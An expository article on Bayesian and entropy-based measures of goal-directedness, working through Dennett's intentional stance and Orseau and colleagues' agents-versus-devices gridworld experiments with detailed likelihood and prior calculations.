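# Bayesian and entropy-based measures of goal-directedness

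## Judging whether a system has goals by predicting its behaviour

A system is goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour aims at some outcome, as a hungry mouse's aims at food and a chess program's at checkmate. Researchers want to measure this property, partly because many worries about harm from artificial intelligence concern systems that pursue goals. Identifying a goal by inspecting the inside of a brain or a large neural network is hard, so one family of formal measures uses behaviour instead. An observer predicts what the system will do assuming it is optimising something, then predicts it again using a description that mentions no goal. The score increases with how much the first prediction improves on the second.

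There are two main measures of this kind. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent, which optimises something, rather than a device, which merely responds to its inputs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better the best goal-based prediction does than random guessing.

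### Dennett's stances

Both groups start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three stances a person might take to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, the predictor applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, which would work in principle but involves far too many variables to be practical. From the design stance, the predictor learns the program and assumes that the machine runs as designed. From the intentional stance, the predictor expects the machine to make the best move, given the goals and rules of chess and the information the machine has about the board. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance. People also predict animals' behaviour from the intentional stance. Someone who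 watches a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another knows which way it will run without knowing anything about its nerves.

The computer need not really have desires to meet Dennett's 1971 definition, which requires only that ascribing desires to it yields good predictions. Someone who prefers to speak of "goal-specifications" will make the same predictions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and claimed that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense. The formal measures do not need this stronger claim. They take from Dennett the principle that an observer is justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour.

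It is easy to find a goal that fits a system's behaviour but doesn't help to predict it. Dennett's example is the lectern in a lecture room. Suppose it wants above all to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett argues that this story adds nothing, because everybody already knew that the lectern would not move and chose the desire to suit. Attributing a goal therefore has to let the observer predict something that a description without the goal would not have predicted as well.

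### A stone, a thermostat and a go program

Orseau and colleagues drop the design stance and recast the other two as kinds of description. A device description states directly which outputs follow which inputs. An agent description states what the system optimises, and the observer has to work out the outputs from that. They illustrate possible outcomes of comparing the two with three informal cases adapted from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007).

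Newton's laws directly predict the parabolic path of a thrown stone, so the stone is better described as a device than as a system with goals. An observer who said that the stone "wants" to reach the ground would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path.

A thermostat is a borderline case. It can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

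AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go, contains a policy network, a neural network that proposes a move directly from the position on the board. The network is entirely reactive in the sense that it doesn't search through possible continuations, as the full program does, but it still plays at a high level. A mechanical description of the network is mostly an enormous list of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas its goal, winning at go, can be stated in a few words.

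Anyone who had the go network's weights could compute its every output exactly, which nobody can do from the goal alone. The goal's advantage is that it predicts much of the network's behaviour in a short statement. A measure in Dennett's spirit therefore has to weigh accuracy against complexity, or else consider only simple rival descriptions. The example also shows that calling a system an "agent" in this sense implies nothing about whether it plans internally.

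Bennett's appeal to unity in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers an explanation of why the thermostat is a tie and the network is not. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensations. These behaviours share a goal, but a physiological account is unlikely to find anything that they have in common and other behaviours lack. A plain thermostat has one input and one response, so it has no varied behaviours for a goal to unify. Dennett imagines adding an eye that recognises shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. He argues that the richer machine has a better claim to beliefs about heat in particular, but each addition also lengthens the mechanical rule, while the goal stays about as short as before.

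### Basic terms

Expressing "helps to predict" as a number requires a few terms, all of which can be illustrated with a mouse in a maze. At each fork, the smell of cheese comes from the left or the right.

A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the mouse's policy might be to turn towards the smell with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. A **utility function** represents a goal by assigning a number to each outcome, such as 1 for getting the cheese and 0 for missing it. Research on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error, usually uses a reward function, which assigns a number at each step.

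A **Markov decision process**, or MDP, is a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The maze is an MDP if the square where the mouse lands depends only on its current square and the step it takes, not on how it got there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the standard form of an MDP, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of moving between states, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy maximises the expected total discounted reward.

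Suppose the mouse passes ten forks and turns towards the smell at nine of them. The **likelihood** of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed behaviour if the hypothesis is true. If the mouse seeks cheese and errs one time in ten, the probability of this sequence of turns is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. If it turns at random, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the sequence is about forty times as probable under the first hypothesis. Multiplying many probabilities quickly produces very small numbers, so researchers add their logarithms instead. With natural logarithms the unit is the **nat**, and a factor of forty is about 3.7 nats, or 0.37 per turn. A perfect prediction of a two-way choice scores 0.69 nats, or one bit, higher than a coin toss.

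The **entropy** of a policy is how unpredictable the system's actions are, on average, given its situation. It is 0.69 nats per turn for a mouse that turns at random, about 0.33 for the cheese-seeking mouse, and zero for a mouse that always turns left. Low entropy alone is not evidence of a goal, or at least not of this goal. If the smell comes from the left at only five of the ten forks, the cheese hypothesis predicts the always-left mouse's turns far worse than the random-turning hypothesis does.

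A **prior** is the weight an observer gives to a hypothesis before seeing any behaviour, and the **posterior odds** are the ratio of the probabilities of two hypotheses afterwards. The observer calculates the posterior odds by multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods. After watching the same ten turns, an observer who began at even odds between cheese-seeking and random turning ends at forty to one for cheese-seeking, while one who began at a hundred to one against cheese-seeking ends at about five to two against it.

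### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is a similar task in machine learning. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explains that inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring a reward function from behaviour. Rawat and Rust report that an early application to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes in a held-out sample, and that a later one inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Both applications assumed that the travellers had goals and tried to infer them. The method cannot show that a system has no goal, and would return a reward function even for a falling stone. MacDermott and colleagues explain that inverse reinforcement learning identifies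 which goal a system is optimising, while their measure estimates the extent to which it is optimising one. Much of the mathematics still carries over. Orseau and colleagues use a Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning to infer the probability that a system is an agent, rather than a reward function.

### What every measure has to settle

Calculating a goal-directedness score requires deciding how an optimiser behaves, which alternative description of the system to compare against, and which goals the system could have. Each decision can change the conclusion about a system, even if everyone agrees on how it behaves.

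Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as circumstances require. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) objects to this proposal by raising the question of what it is to behave rationally, which becomes a practical question when computing likelihoods. A perfect optimiser never takes an inferior action, so a hypothesis of perfect optimisation assigns zero probability to any run that contains a mistake. The measure therefore needs a model of error, which might treat all mistakes as equally likely or treat serious mistakes as rarer than minor ones. A chess player who often picks the second-best move but never gives away the queen looks more purposeful under the second model. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites a proof that inferring rewards is impossible if nothing constrains how rational the person is, since a skilful pursuer of one outcome and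 an incompetent pursuer of its opposite can behave identically.

How goal-directed a system like the thermostat appears depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. Random guessing gives each position of the switch a probability of one half. The hypothesis that the thermostat keeps the room near its setting predicts better than that by almost 0.69 nats at every step, so the thermostat counts as strongly goal-directed by this standard. The same hypothesis predicts no better than the rule "heat when cold", so that comparison favours neither.

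A rival predictor can also be too strong. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett to consider Martians who could predict everything on Wall Street from the motions of its particles. Assuming that brokers want things would not improve the Martians' predictions. Dennett replied that they would still miss a real pattern, because countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords all amount to ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and the market carries on in the same way whichever of them occurs. That seems right, but a score that counts only predictive gain would still give every human being zero when the rival is the Martians' physics.

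A measure that allows every possible goal is useless, because one of them will always fit the system's behaviour exactly. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always set the reward for an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the system takes it. On a standard model of error, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, this method reproduces any policy exactly. A reward of zero everywhere does not cause the same problem. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that such a reward is consistent with any behaviour, but it makes every action equally good, so the hypothesis predicts no better than chance.

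McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that for any deterministic behaviour there is some combination of a goal and an environment for which that behaviour, and no other, is optimal. In one combination that always works, the system "believes" that any departure from its actual behaviour would permanently remove all chance of success. This is a formal version of the lectern example. McGregor and colleagues suggest that the result challenges the Bayesian approach of Orseau and colleagues, because optimal systems have no distinctive class of behaviour. Their construction lets the observer choose the environment as well as the goal. A measure that holds the environment fixed allows fewer such explanations, but it still has to restrict the goals. MacDermott and colleagues mention two remedies, which are to stop the utility function from depending on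 the system's own actions and to penalise complicated utility functions.

Even with a sensible list of goals, an observer must decide how specifically to describe each one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether the mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective quantity, because a score measures only how well a chosen formal model fits the system. Orseau and colleagues also describe their own result as a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. However, although observers are free to choose the error model, rival and list of goals, the system's behaviour then determines the result. Dennett made a similar distinction, holding that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free, while the facts about its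 success or failure are perfectly objective.

Orseau and colleagues assume an optimiser that takes a best action except for some proportion of slips, all equally likely. They compare it with a mixture of devices, which is a weighted average of the predictions of many input-output rules. In their experiments, they allow four goals, one for each coloured balloon in a small grid. MacDermott and colleagues assume a maximum entropy policy, the most random policy that still reaches a given expected utility, and compare it with uniformly random action. They allow either a single named utility function or a whole class, such as every utility function of some chosen set of variables.

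## The Bayesian comparison of agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues treat the choice between an agent and a device as an ordinary problem of Bayesian inference. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares the likelihoods of the two descriptions. The comparison is complicated because each description covers many hypotheses. A device could follow any of many rules, and an agent could have any of several goals and make mistakes at any rate.

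The observer does not know which device might have produced the outputs, so it gives each possible device a prior weight, with the weights adding up to one. The likelihood of the device hypothesis is then the weighted average of the probabilities that the individual devices assign to the observed outputs. This average is the device mixture, and Orseau and colleagues build a similar mixture for agents. If the correct device has weight w, the mixture assigns the outputs at least w times the probability that the correct device assigns them. Its total log loss is therefore at most ln(1/w) nats higher than the correct device's, however long the sequence is. The same bound applies to the agent mixture, so if a system has one of four equally weighted goals, not knowing which one adds at most 1.39 nats.

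In principle the mixtures could cover every computable device and every computable goal, and MacDermott and colleagues describe the method as using this kind of universal prior over utility functions. The experiments used much smaller mixtures, with 24-entry rules for the devices and four equally weighted goals for the agents.

### The gridworld

The system in the experiments is a yellow triangle on a small grid with walls, and at each step it moves up, down, left or right. Four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) stay at fixed squares. The experimenter supplies a sequence of moves, and the observer judges whether the triangle is pursuing one of the balloons or merely reacting to its surroundings.

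A device's rule can depend on the triangle's last move and the contents of the next square in that direction. The last move had one of four directions, and the square can be a wall, be empty or hold one of the four balloons, so there are 24 possible contexts. A rule that fixes one move for each context is a table with 24 entries, and there are 4²⁴ such tables, about 280 trillion. One of them makes the triangle travel along the walls by repeating its last move until there is a wall ahead and then turning.

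Devices can also be unreliable. In each context, Orseau and colleagues allow any set of probabilities for the four moves and treat all such sets as equally likely beforehand. The average over all of them has a simple closed form. Suppose the triangle is in some context n times, and in that context it moves up n₁ times, down n₂ times, left n₃ times and right n₄ times. The context then contributes the factor

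3! × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × n₄! / (n + 3)!

and the likelihood of the device hypothesis is the product of these factors over all the contexts that the triangle visits.

The formula is easier to understand as a running prediction. Before each move, the observer counts how often the triangle has made each of the four moves in this context, adds one to each count, and divides by the new total. In a new context, every move has probability 1/4. If the triangle goes left every time it is in that context, the probability of "left" rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. Under the device hypothesis, the observer's predictions are therefore no better than guessing in a new context, and improve only through repetition.

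### The likelihood for an agent

For an agent, the observer starts with a goal and works out the moves. The grid is a Markov decision process (MDP) whose state is the triangle's row and column. For the red goal, for example, the reward is 1 for reaching the red balloon and 0 everywhere else. Solving this MDP gives a value to each move from each square, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what can follow. Because discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner it comes, the best moves are those that begin a shortest route to the balloon, and sometimes two moves tie.

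The agent takes a best move with probability 1 − ε, where ε is its error rate. If b of the four moves tie for best, each of them has probability (1 − ε)/b, and each of the others has probability ε/(4 − b). This differs slightly from the ε-greedy policy, a standard model in reinforcement learning, in that ε-greedy errors are random choices among all the moves, including the best ones. Orseau and colleagues excluded the best moves from the errors so that they could average over ε exactly.

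The observer doesn't know ε, and gives equal weight to every value from 0 to 1. If the triangle takes T steps and k of them are best moves for a particular goal, the likelihood for that goal is

1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/b for each best move) × (1/(4 − b) for each other move)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways of choosing k steps out of T. The likelihood of the agent hypothesis is the average of this quantity over the four goals.

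This is also a running prediction. The observer starts with a probability of 1/2 that the next move is a best one, and this rises to 2/3 after one best move, 3/4 after two in a row, and so on. Unlike the device prediction, this one carries over to new contexts, so once the triangle has made several good moves towards the red balloon, the observer expects another good move there too.

Letting ε go up to 1 is rather generous. When only one of the four moves is best, a random mover misses it three times in four, so an agent with ε above 3/4 does worse at its goal than chance. A triangle that avoided the red balloon would therefore count as pursuing it very badly. This makes little difference in practice. Ten steps that are never the single best move for a goal have a likelihood of about 1/650,000 under that goal, compared with 1/1,050,000 under random guessing.

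Orseau and colleagues give the agent and device hypotheses prior weights of one half each. If A is the likelihood of the agent hypothesis and D is the likelihood of the device hypothesis, the posterior probability that the system is an agent is

A / (A + D)

and the posterior odds are simply A to D. The same calculation also gives the probability of each goal, so the observer learns which balloon the triangle is probably after as well as whether it is after one.

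### A ten-step example

Suppose the triangle takes ten steps, each the single best move towards the magenta balloon, and the path as a whole is a poor route to any other balloon. For the magenta goal, T and k are both 10, so C(T, k) is 1 and the likelihood is 1/11. That goal has a weight of one quarter, and the other three goals add almost nothing, so A is about 1/44.

D depends on how often the triangle repeats the same action in the same context. If the triangle visits five contexts twice each and always repeats what it did there, each context contributes 3! × 2!/5!, or 1/10, so D is 1/100,000. The odds are then about 2,270 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. If the path instead runs straight down a corridor, the triangle is in the same context all ten times, and D is 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286. The odds fall to 6.5 to 1.

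It is odd that the agent hypothesis wins in the corridor. A ball that rolled ten squares in a straight line and hit the magenta balloon would get exactly the same score, and Orseau and colleagues treat a thrown stone as a clear case of a device. A longer corridor would only raise the odds for an agent, which are (T + 2)(T + 3)/24 for a straight run of T steps. They pass even odds at the third step and reach 44 to 1 by the thirtieth. The cause is the flat priors. The observer has one unknown number to estimate for an agent, its error rate, but three for each context of a device, since four probabilities that add up to one leave three free. Devices that always do the same thing are a small part of that larger space. A prior that favoured reliable devices could reverse the result for the ball.

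Mistakes and ties both weaken the case for an agent. One mistake in the ten steps reduces A from 1/44 to 1/1,320. In an open room, a balloon diagonally across from the triangle leaves two equally good moves at most squares. The goal doesn't determine which one the triangle will take, so each tied step halves the likelihood. Evidence of a goal is therefore strongest when there is only one good way to reach it. If all ten steps are ties, A is about 1/45,000, and the odds favoring an agent over the device that visits five contexts drop from 2,270:1 to just over 2:1, even though the triangle made no mistakes.

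### What the trajectories scored

Orseau and colleagues report their results as negative log-likelihoods of the whole path, in nats. A lower number means a better prediction, and a gap of 2.3 nats means that one hypothesis makes the path ten times as probable as the other does.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured hypothesis and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device, by 19.4 |
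| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent, by 6.85 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent, by 11.49 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device, by 25.46 |
| Changing goals, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent, by 34.18 |
| Changing goals, switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 | device, by 27.66 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, by 2.47 |

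The circling path is the clearest example of a device. A triangle that circles in open space meets only four contexts and always makes the same move in a given context. If it visits three of them six times each and the fourth seven times, the formula gives 18.08 nats. The 18.01 in the table should probably be 18.08, which also agrees with the gap of 19.40 that Orseau and colleagues report. Guessing each of the 25 moves at random gives 34.7 nats, and the device hypothesis does far better than this, while the agent hypothesis does slightly worse.

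The direct route to the magenta balloon gives odds of about 940 to 1 for an agent. The slow route to the blue balloon takes 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but gives odds of about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is difficult to reach, which makes up for the inefficiency. Random guessing has a log loss of 91.5 nats over 66 steps. The device hypothesis reduces this by only 8 nats, while the agent hypothesis reduces it by more than 19. The path is also long, so the agent hypothesis's small advantage at each step (about 0.17 nats) adds up.

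So the less efficient triangle gets the higher odds. This isn't a mistake in the method, because the posterior expresses how confident an observer should be that the system has one of the listed goals, and an observer can be more confident about an inefficient system watched for a long time than about an efficient one watched briefly. Measuring how strongly a system is directed at its goal requires a different number, such as the inferred error rate or the gain per step.

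The figures for the wall-following path don't agree. Negative log probabilities of 20.09 nats for the device and 45.55 nats for the agent imply that the negative logarithm of the agent's posterior probability is 25.46, but the reported value is 17.24. At least one of the three figures must be wrong, perhaps in only one digit. Either way, the comparison favors a device, with odds of about 110 billion to 1 if the first two figures are right and about 30 million to 1 if the reported posterior is right.

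Orseau and colleagues concede that this path looks more like an agent's than circling does, and that one might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". They reply that a simple reactive rule accounts for the behaviour and removes the appearance of agency. However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, so the calculation never compared it with the rule. The goal probably wouldn't have done well, because all four moves avoid walls equally well when the triangle is far from any wall. There, the goal predicts no better than guessing, while the rule predicts that the triangle will carry straight on.

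### Changing goals midway

The calculation so far assumes that a single goal explains the whole path, but people often abandon one goal for another. In one of the experiments, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it, and goes to the green balloon instead. An observer who assumes that it wanted the green balloon all along has to treat the first part of the path as a series of mistakes, and one who assumes that it wanted the other balloon has to treat the second part that way. Either way, the observer estimates a high error rate and predicts poorly, even though the triangle always moves sensibly towards one of the balloons.

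Orseau and colleagues fix this with a switching prior, a technique borrowed from data compression. After each step t, the observer updates the weights of the four goals by Bayes' rule, multiplies them all by t/(t + 1), and divides the remaining 1/(t + 1) equally among the goals. This keeps every goal's weight from falling to nearly nothing. After step 20, every goal has a weight of at least 1/84, however badly it has predicted the path, so its weight can recover within a few moves if the triangle turns towards that goal.

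The exact average over ε doesn't combine well with switching, so Orseau and colleagues run the switching calculation for 50 evenly spaced error rates from 0 to 1 and average the results. They warn that this approximation may get worse after a few hundred steps, which is longer than most of their paths.

If switches are not allowed, predicting the path from a goal gives a log loss of 92.14 nats, against 64.49 for a device, so the odds are about a trillion to one for a device. Allowing switches reduces the loss for an agent to 30.30 nats, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one for an agent. The weights also show the triangle's apparent intentions step by step. From step 3 the observer can tell that it isn't heading for the magenta balloon, and this becomes clearer at step 10, when it enters a corridor, but the observer can't yet tell which of the other balloons it is heading for. When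 it turns back, its target is uncertain again until after it passes the entrance to the middle corridor, when the green balloon becomes the obvious target.

When the goal can change at any step, a penalty for each switch keeps an observer from explaining a random walk as a series of very brief goals. A switch at step 20 adds a penalty of ln 21 + ln 4, or about 4.4 nats. Predicting a move perfectly saves only 1.39 nats compared with guessing, so the new goal has to predict at least four moves to offset the switch. Paths with a constant goal are penalised too, but by at most ln(T + 1) nats for a path of T steps, which is 3.9 nats for 50 steps. Orseau and colleagues found that allowing switches made little difference to their other trajectories.

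The comparison is still somewhat uneven, because agents may change their goals partway through but devices may not change their rules. A fairer test would have allowed both, though the gap of 34 nats would probably have remained, because an observer who supposes that a device has adopted a new rule has to estimate its probabilities again in every context. For this trajectory, the result also depends heavily on what counts as having a goal. The moves are the same in both rows of the table, but the evidence differs by 62 nats depending on whether goals are assumed to stay constant.

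### When neither description is any good

The random path exposes a different weakness. The triangle chose each of its 100 moves at random, and the posterior probability that it is a device came out at 0.92. Yet guessing uniformly, with probability 1/4 for every move, would cost 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats. The device hypothesis costs 141.64 and the agent hypothesis 144.11, so an observer would have done better to ignore both. (The published counts of moves by context add up to 99, not 100, and they reproduce the device figure of 141.64 exactly. Guessing 99 moves costs 137.2 nats, which makes the device hypothesis look slightly worse still.)

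Both mixtures include random movement as a special case. A device whose four moves are equally likely in every context moves at random, and an agent with a high enough error rate comes close. But each mixture also spreads its weight over many other possibilities, which does not help it fit this path. The device calculation estimates a separate set of probabilities for each of the eight contexts the triangle visited, although any patterns in them were accidental. For instance, the triangle happened to go right all four times after moving up and meeting a wall. The best-fitting error rate for the agent was around 0.6. Random movement would produce roughly that rate on this grid, because it misses 75 per cent of the time on squares with one best move and half the time on squares with two.

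Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that random behaviour is hard to explain as the product of either an agent or a device. The posterior doesn't show this, because their model assumes that every trajectory comes from one or the other. The two probabilities must add up to one, so a posterior of 0.92 for the device hypothesis means only that it is the less bad of the two. Someone who saw the posterior without the likelihoods would take it as fairly good evidence of a mechanical rule.

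The obvious fix is to add random movement as a third hypothesis. With a prior of one third for each, it would receive about 95 per cent of the posterior probability on this path, and the device hypothesis most of the rest. This would handle random movement but not other behaviour that neither mixture describes. A more general approach is to test each hypothesis on its own, by checking whether the observed behaviour is what one would expect if it were true. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) studies such tests for hypotheses about how another agent behaves. One of its experiments simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. Applied to both the agent and the device mixture, such a test could reject both, which posterior odds cannot do.

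### What hand-made paths can establish

Orseau and colleagues used the trajectories as demonstrations, choosing most of them as clear examples of agent or device behaviour. The calculation classified them as intended, though one needed the switching prior. A useful method has to get such cases right, for example by not classifying circling as purposeful. The results also show that the method needs no labelled examples of agents and devices to learn from. But a few clear cases don't show how often it would misclassify unclear ones. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) similarly criticises Orseau and colleagues for testing their method only in small gridworlds.

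There is also no independent fact against which to check the classifications. If a person steers the triangle in circles, the calculation still classifies it as a device, even though the circling carries out that person's plan. This is not an objection from Dennett's point of view, but it means that the experiments could not have shown, for example, that the method detects planning.

The agent calculation also uses much more information than a device receives: the triangle's exact position and a complete map, rather than the last move and the contents of one square. If the magenta balloon gave off a smell, a device could follow the rule "move to the neighbouring square where the smell is strongest". This device would react to its inputs as mechanically as the wall-follower does, and it would predict the direct route to the balloon about as well as the goal does. The comparison would then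 be close to a tie, as it is for the thermostat, or would depend on which description had the higher prior weight. The agent hypothesis is therefore favoured by 6.85 nats on that path partly because devices receive so little information.

The list of goals is just as narrow. A triangle that headed straight for an empty corner of the grid would have an obvious purpose, but the agent hypothesis would predict its path well only if a balloon happened to lie in the same direction. Within these limits the result is sound. Of the descriptions available to the observer, goals best predict the routes to the balloons, and reactive rules best predict the circling and wall-following. Orseau and colleagues suggest that their approach could help design environments that encourage trained systems to become agents. That would require applying it to learned policies, which these experiments did not do.

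### Comparison with human judgements

Orseau and colleagues wanted a definition that didn't rest on human intuitions, but they thought it would be informative to compare its results with people's judgments. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, though several psychology experiments have done something similar.

Shu, Kryven and colleagues (2020), in *Adventures in Flatland*, showed 120 people short animations of three circles that pushed, helped and obstructed one another. A model that infers goals by simulating planning agents matched people's judgements about the circles' goals with a correlation of 0.84. But participants learned from the instructions which circles were agents and which was an object, so the experiment did not test whether people and the model would agree on which circles were agents.

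In *A unified psychological space for human perception of physical and social events*, Shu, Peng and colleagues (2021) asked thirty students to watch animations of two moving dots and classify each animation as two people interacting, a person with an object, or two objects. The researchers' model gave each dot two scores. The first measured how far the dot's motion departed from the predictions of a learned physics model. The second measured how much more probable the motion was if the dot was pursuing one of two goals (leaving the room or blocking the other dot) than if it was moving at random. A classifier that used only these two scores correlated at 0.787 with the participants' average answers. The correlation between participants was 0.728, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

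This gives some support to the general idea that people weigh a mechanical description against a purposeful one, but it doesn't confirm the formula of Orseau and colleagues, which the experiment did not use. Keeping the two scores separate also avoids the forced choice, since a dot can fit the physical model badly without showing signs of a goal.

Participants were more likely to see two lifeless dots as people interacting when an invisible rod or spring connected the dots than when they merely collided. The model made a similar mistake, giving the highest goal score among the purely physical animations to those with rods. An observer whose mechanical explanations don't include the right one tends to see a purpose instead. The same would happen in the gridworld if a triangle followed a smell and the list of devices contained no rule about smells.

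People also seem to start out biased towards explaining behaviour by purposes. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) studied how people distinguish planning from habit, which is roughly the agent-device distinction applied to a single person. Its 264 participants watched someone take the shortest route between work and home, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened, and participants predicted whether the person would take it, as a planner would, or keep to the old route out of habit. After two repetitions 94 per cent predicted the shortcut, and after eight, 86 per cent did. The difference shows that people take repetition as a sign of habit, but they probably don't give it enough weight. The paper cites research on virtual mazes in which most people overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions of a route.

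If the formula and human observers disagreed about a trajectory, then, the cause might be the prior rather than a flaw in the formula, since Orseau and colleagues begin at even odds and people apparently don't. The commuter would be a hard case for both. As long as the old route is the shortest, someone who follows it out of habit makes the best move at every step, and under the formula each of those moves would be evidence for an agent. Evidence of habit appears only when the shortcut opens and the commuter walks past it. When Gershman and colleagues told participants that this had happened and asked them why, 43 per cent of those who had seen two repetitions mentioned habit or routine, as did 57 per cent of those who had seen eight.

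## How the choice of priors changes the verdict

To use Orseau and colleagues' formula, an observer has to choose priors over devices, goals and error rates. The ten-step corridor example, where four goals and flat priors gave odds of 6.5 to 1 in favor of an agent, shows how much these choices can matter.

Suppose the observer thinks the triangle might be heading for any of 100 squares, rather than one of four, and only the magenta balloon's square fits the path. The weight of that goal falls from 1/4 to 1/100, so the agent's likelihood falls from 1/44 to 1/1,100 and the odds become about 3.8 to 1 in favor of a device.

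The prior over devices also affects the verdict. The flat prior adds one to the count of each move, but an observer could add one half instead. This rule, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, is standard in data compression and gives more prior weight to devices that nearly always do the same thing in a given context. After one move to the left, an observer using half counts expects another with probability 1/2, compared with 2/5 under the flat prior. For ten identical moves, switching from the flat prior to half counts raises the device's likelihood from 1/286 to about 1/62 and lowers the odds for an agent to 1.4 to 1.

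| Priors for the ten-step corridor | Agent | Device | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals, whole counts | 1/44 | 1/286 | 6.5 to 1 for agent |
| 100 goals, whole counts | 1/1,100 | 1/286 | 3.8 to 1 for device |
| Four goals, half counts for devices | 1/44 | 1/62 | 1.4 to 1 for agent |
| Four goals, half counts for devices and error rates | 1/23 | 1/62 | 2.8 to 1 for agent |
| Four goals, quarter counts for devices | 1/44 | 1/21 | 2.1 to 1 for device |
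| 100 goals, half counts for devices | 1/1,100 | 1/62 | 18 to 1 for device |

A longer corridor strengthens the case for an agent in some rows but not in others. With 100 goals and whole counts, the odds are even at step 22 and favour an agent from then on. With four goals and whole counts, they reach 438 to 1 for an agent by step 100. With half counts for devices, they are only 4.4 to 1 for an agent at the same step, and with quarter counts they move the other way, to 3.5 to 1 for a device. So the prior can determine both which hypothesis starts ahead and which one gains from more of the same evidence.

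Most of the verdicts on the hand-made paths are less sensitive to the priors than this. Going from four goals to 100 reduces the agent hypothesis's lead by at most 3.2 nats. That lead was 6.85 nats on the direct route to the magenta balloon, so the odds would still be at least 38 to 1 for an agent. On the circling path, using half counts would increase the device's lead from 19.4 nats to about 23.5.

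The random path is another matter. With half counts, the published tally of moves gives the device hypothesis a log loss of 146.55 nats instead of 141.64, while the agent's loss stays at 144.11. The posterior goes from 92 per cent for a device to 92 per cent for an agent, on the same moves. Half counts lead the observer to expect a favourite move in each context, and in most contexts the triangle didn't have one. (Using half counts for the error rate as well would cost the agent hypothesis only about 0.4 nats.)

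### Weighting every program by its length

An observer who distrusts hand-picked lists could allow every device and every goal that a computer program can express. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. Orseau and colleagues propose this universal prior for devices and mention that it could cover goals too.

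If a program of ℓ bits correctly describes the system, the usual bound for mixtures limits the extra log loss to ℓ × 0.69 nats. Orseau and colleagues' conclusion that the observer's initial bias quickly vanishes as evidence comes in is right for predictions of the system's next output, but not for the verdict on whether the system is an agent, because each universal class contains close copies of the other's members.

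Take an agent first. Suppose a planner, a program of c bits, can take any goal and work out the moves that an agent with that goal would make, including the allowance for errors. If a goal u has a description of ℓ(u) bits, then the planner followed by that description is a program of c + ℓ(u) bits. It maps inputs to outputs, so it counts as a device, and it makes exactly the same predictions as the agent. The device mixture therefore contains a copy of every agent, with 2^−c times the agent's weight. Adding up over all goals gives

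D ≥ 2^−c × A, and so A / D ≤ 2^c

where A and D are the likelihoods of the agent and device hypotheses, as before. The odds for an agent can never exceed 2^c, whatever the system does and however long it does it. Orseau and colleagues put the point in words, saying that an "interpreter" for agents bounds the cost of describing an agent as a device. The gridworld experiments had no such ceiling, because none of the devices there had access to a map.

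The bound may be very high. If the planner and its map of the surroundings take 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats, while the largest gap in the gridworld was 34. On the slow route to the blue balloon, the goal's lead grew by about 0.17 nats per step, so a lead of 693 nats would take about 4,000 steps. The argument also works only if a computer can run the planner. The purest form of a universal prior over goals requires working backwards from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no program can compute. Any real system's planning is computable, though, so the bound applies to it.

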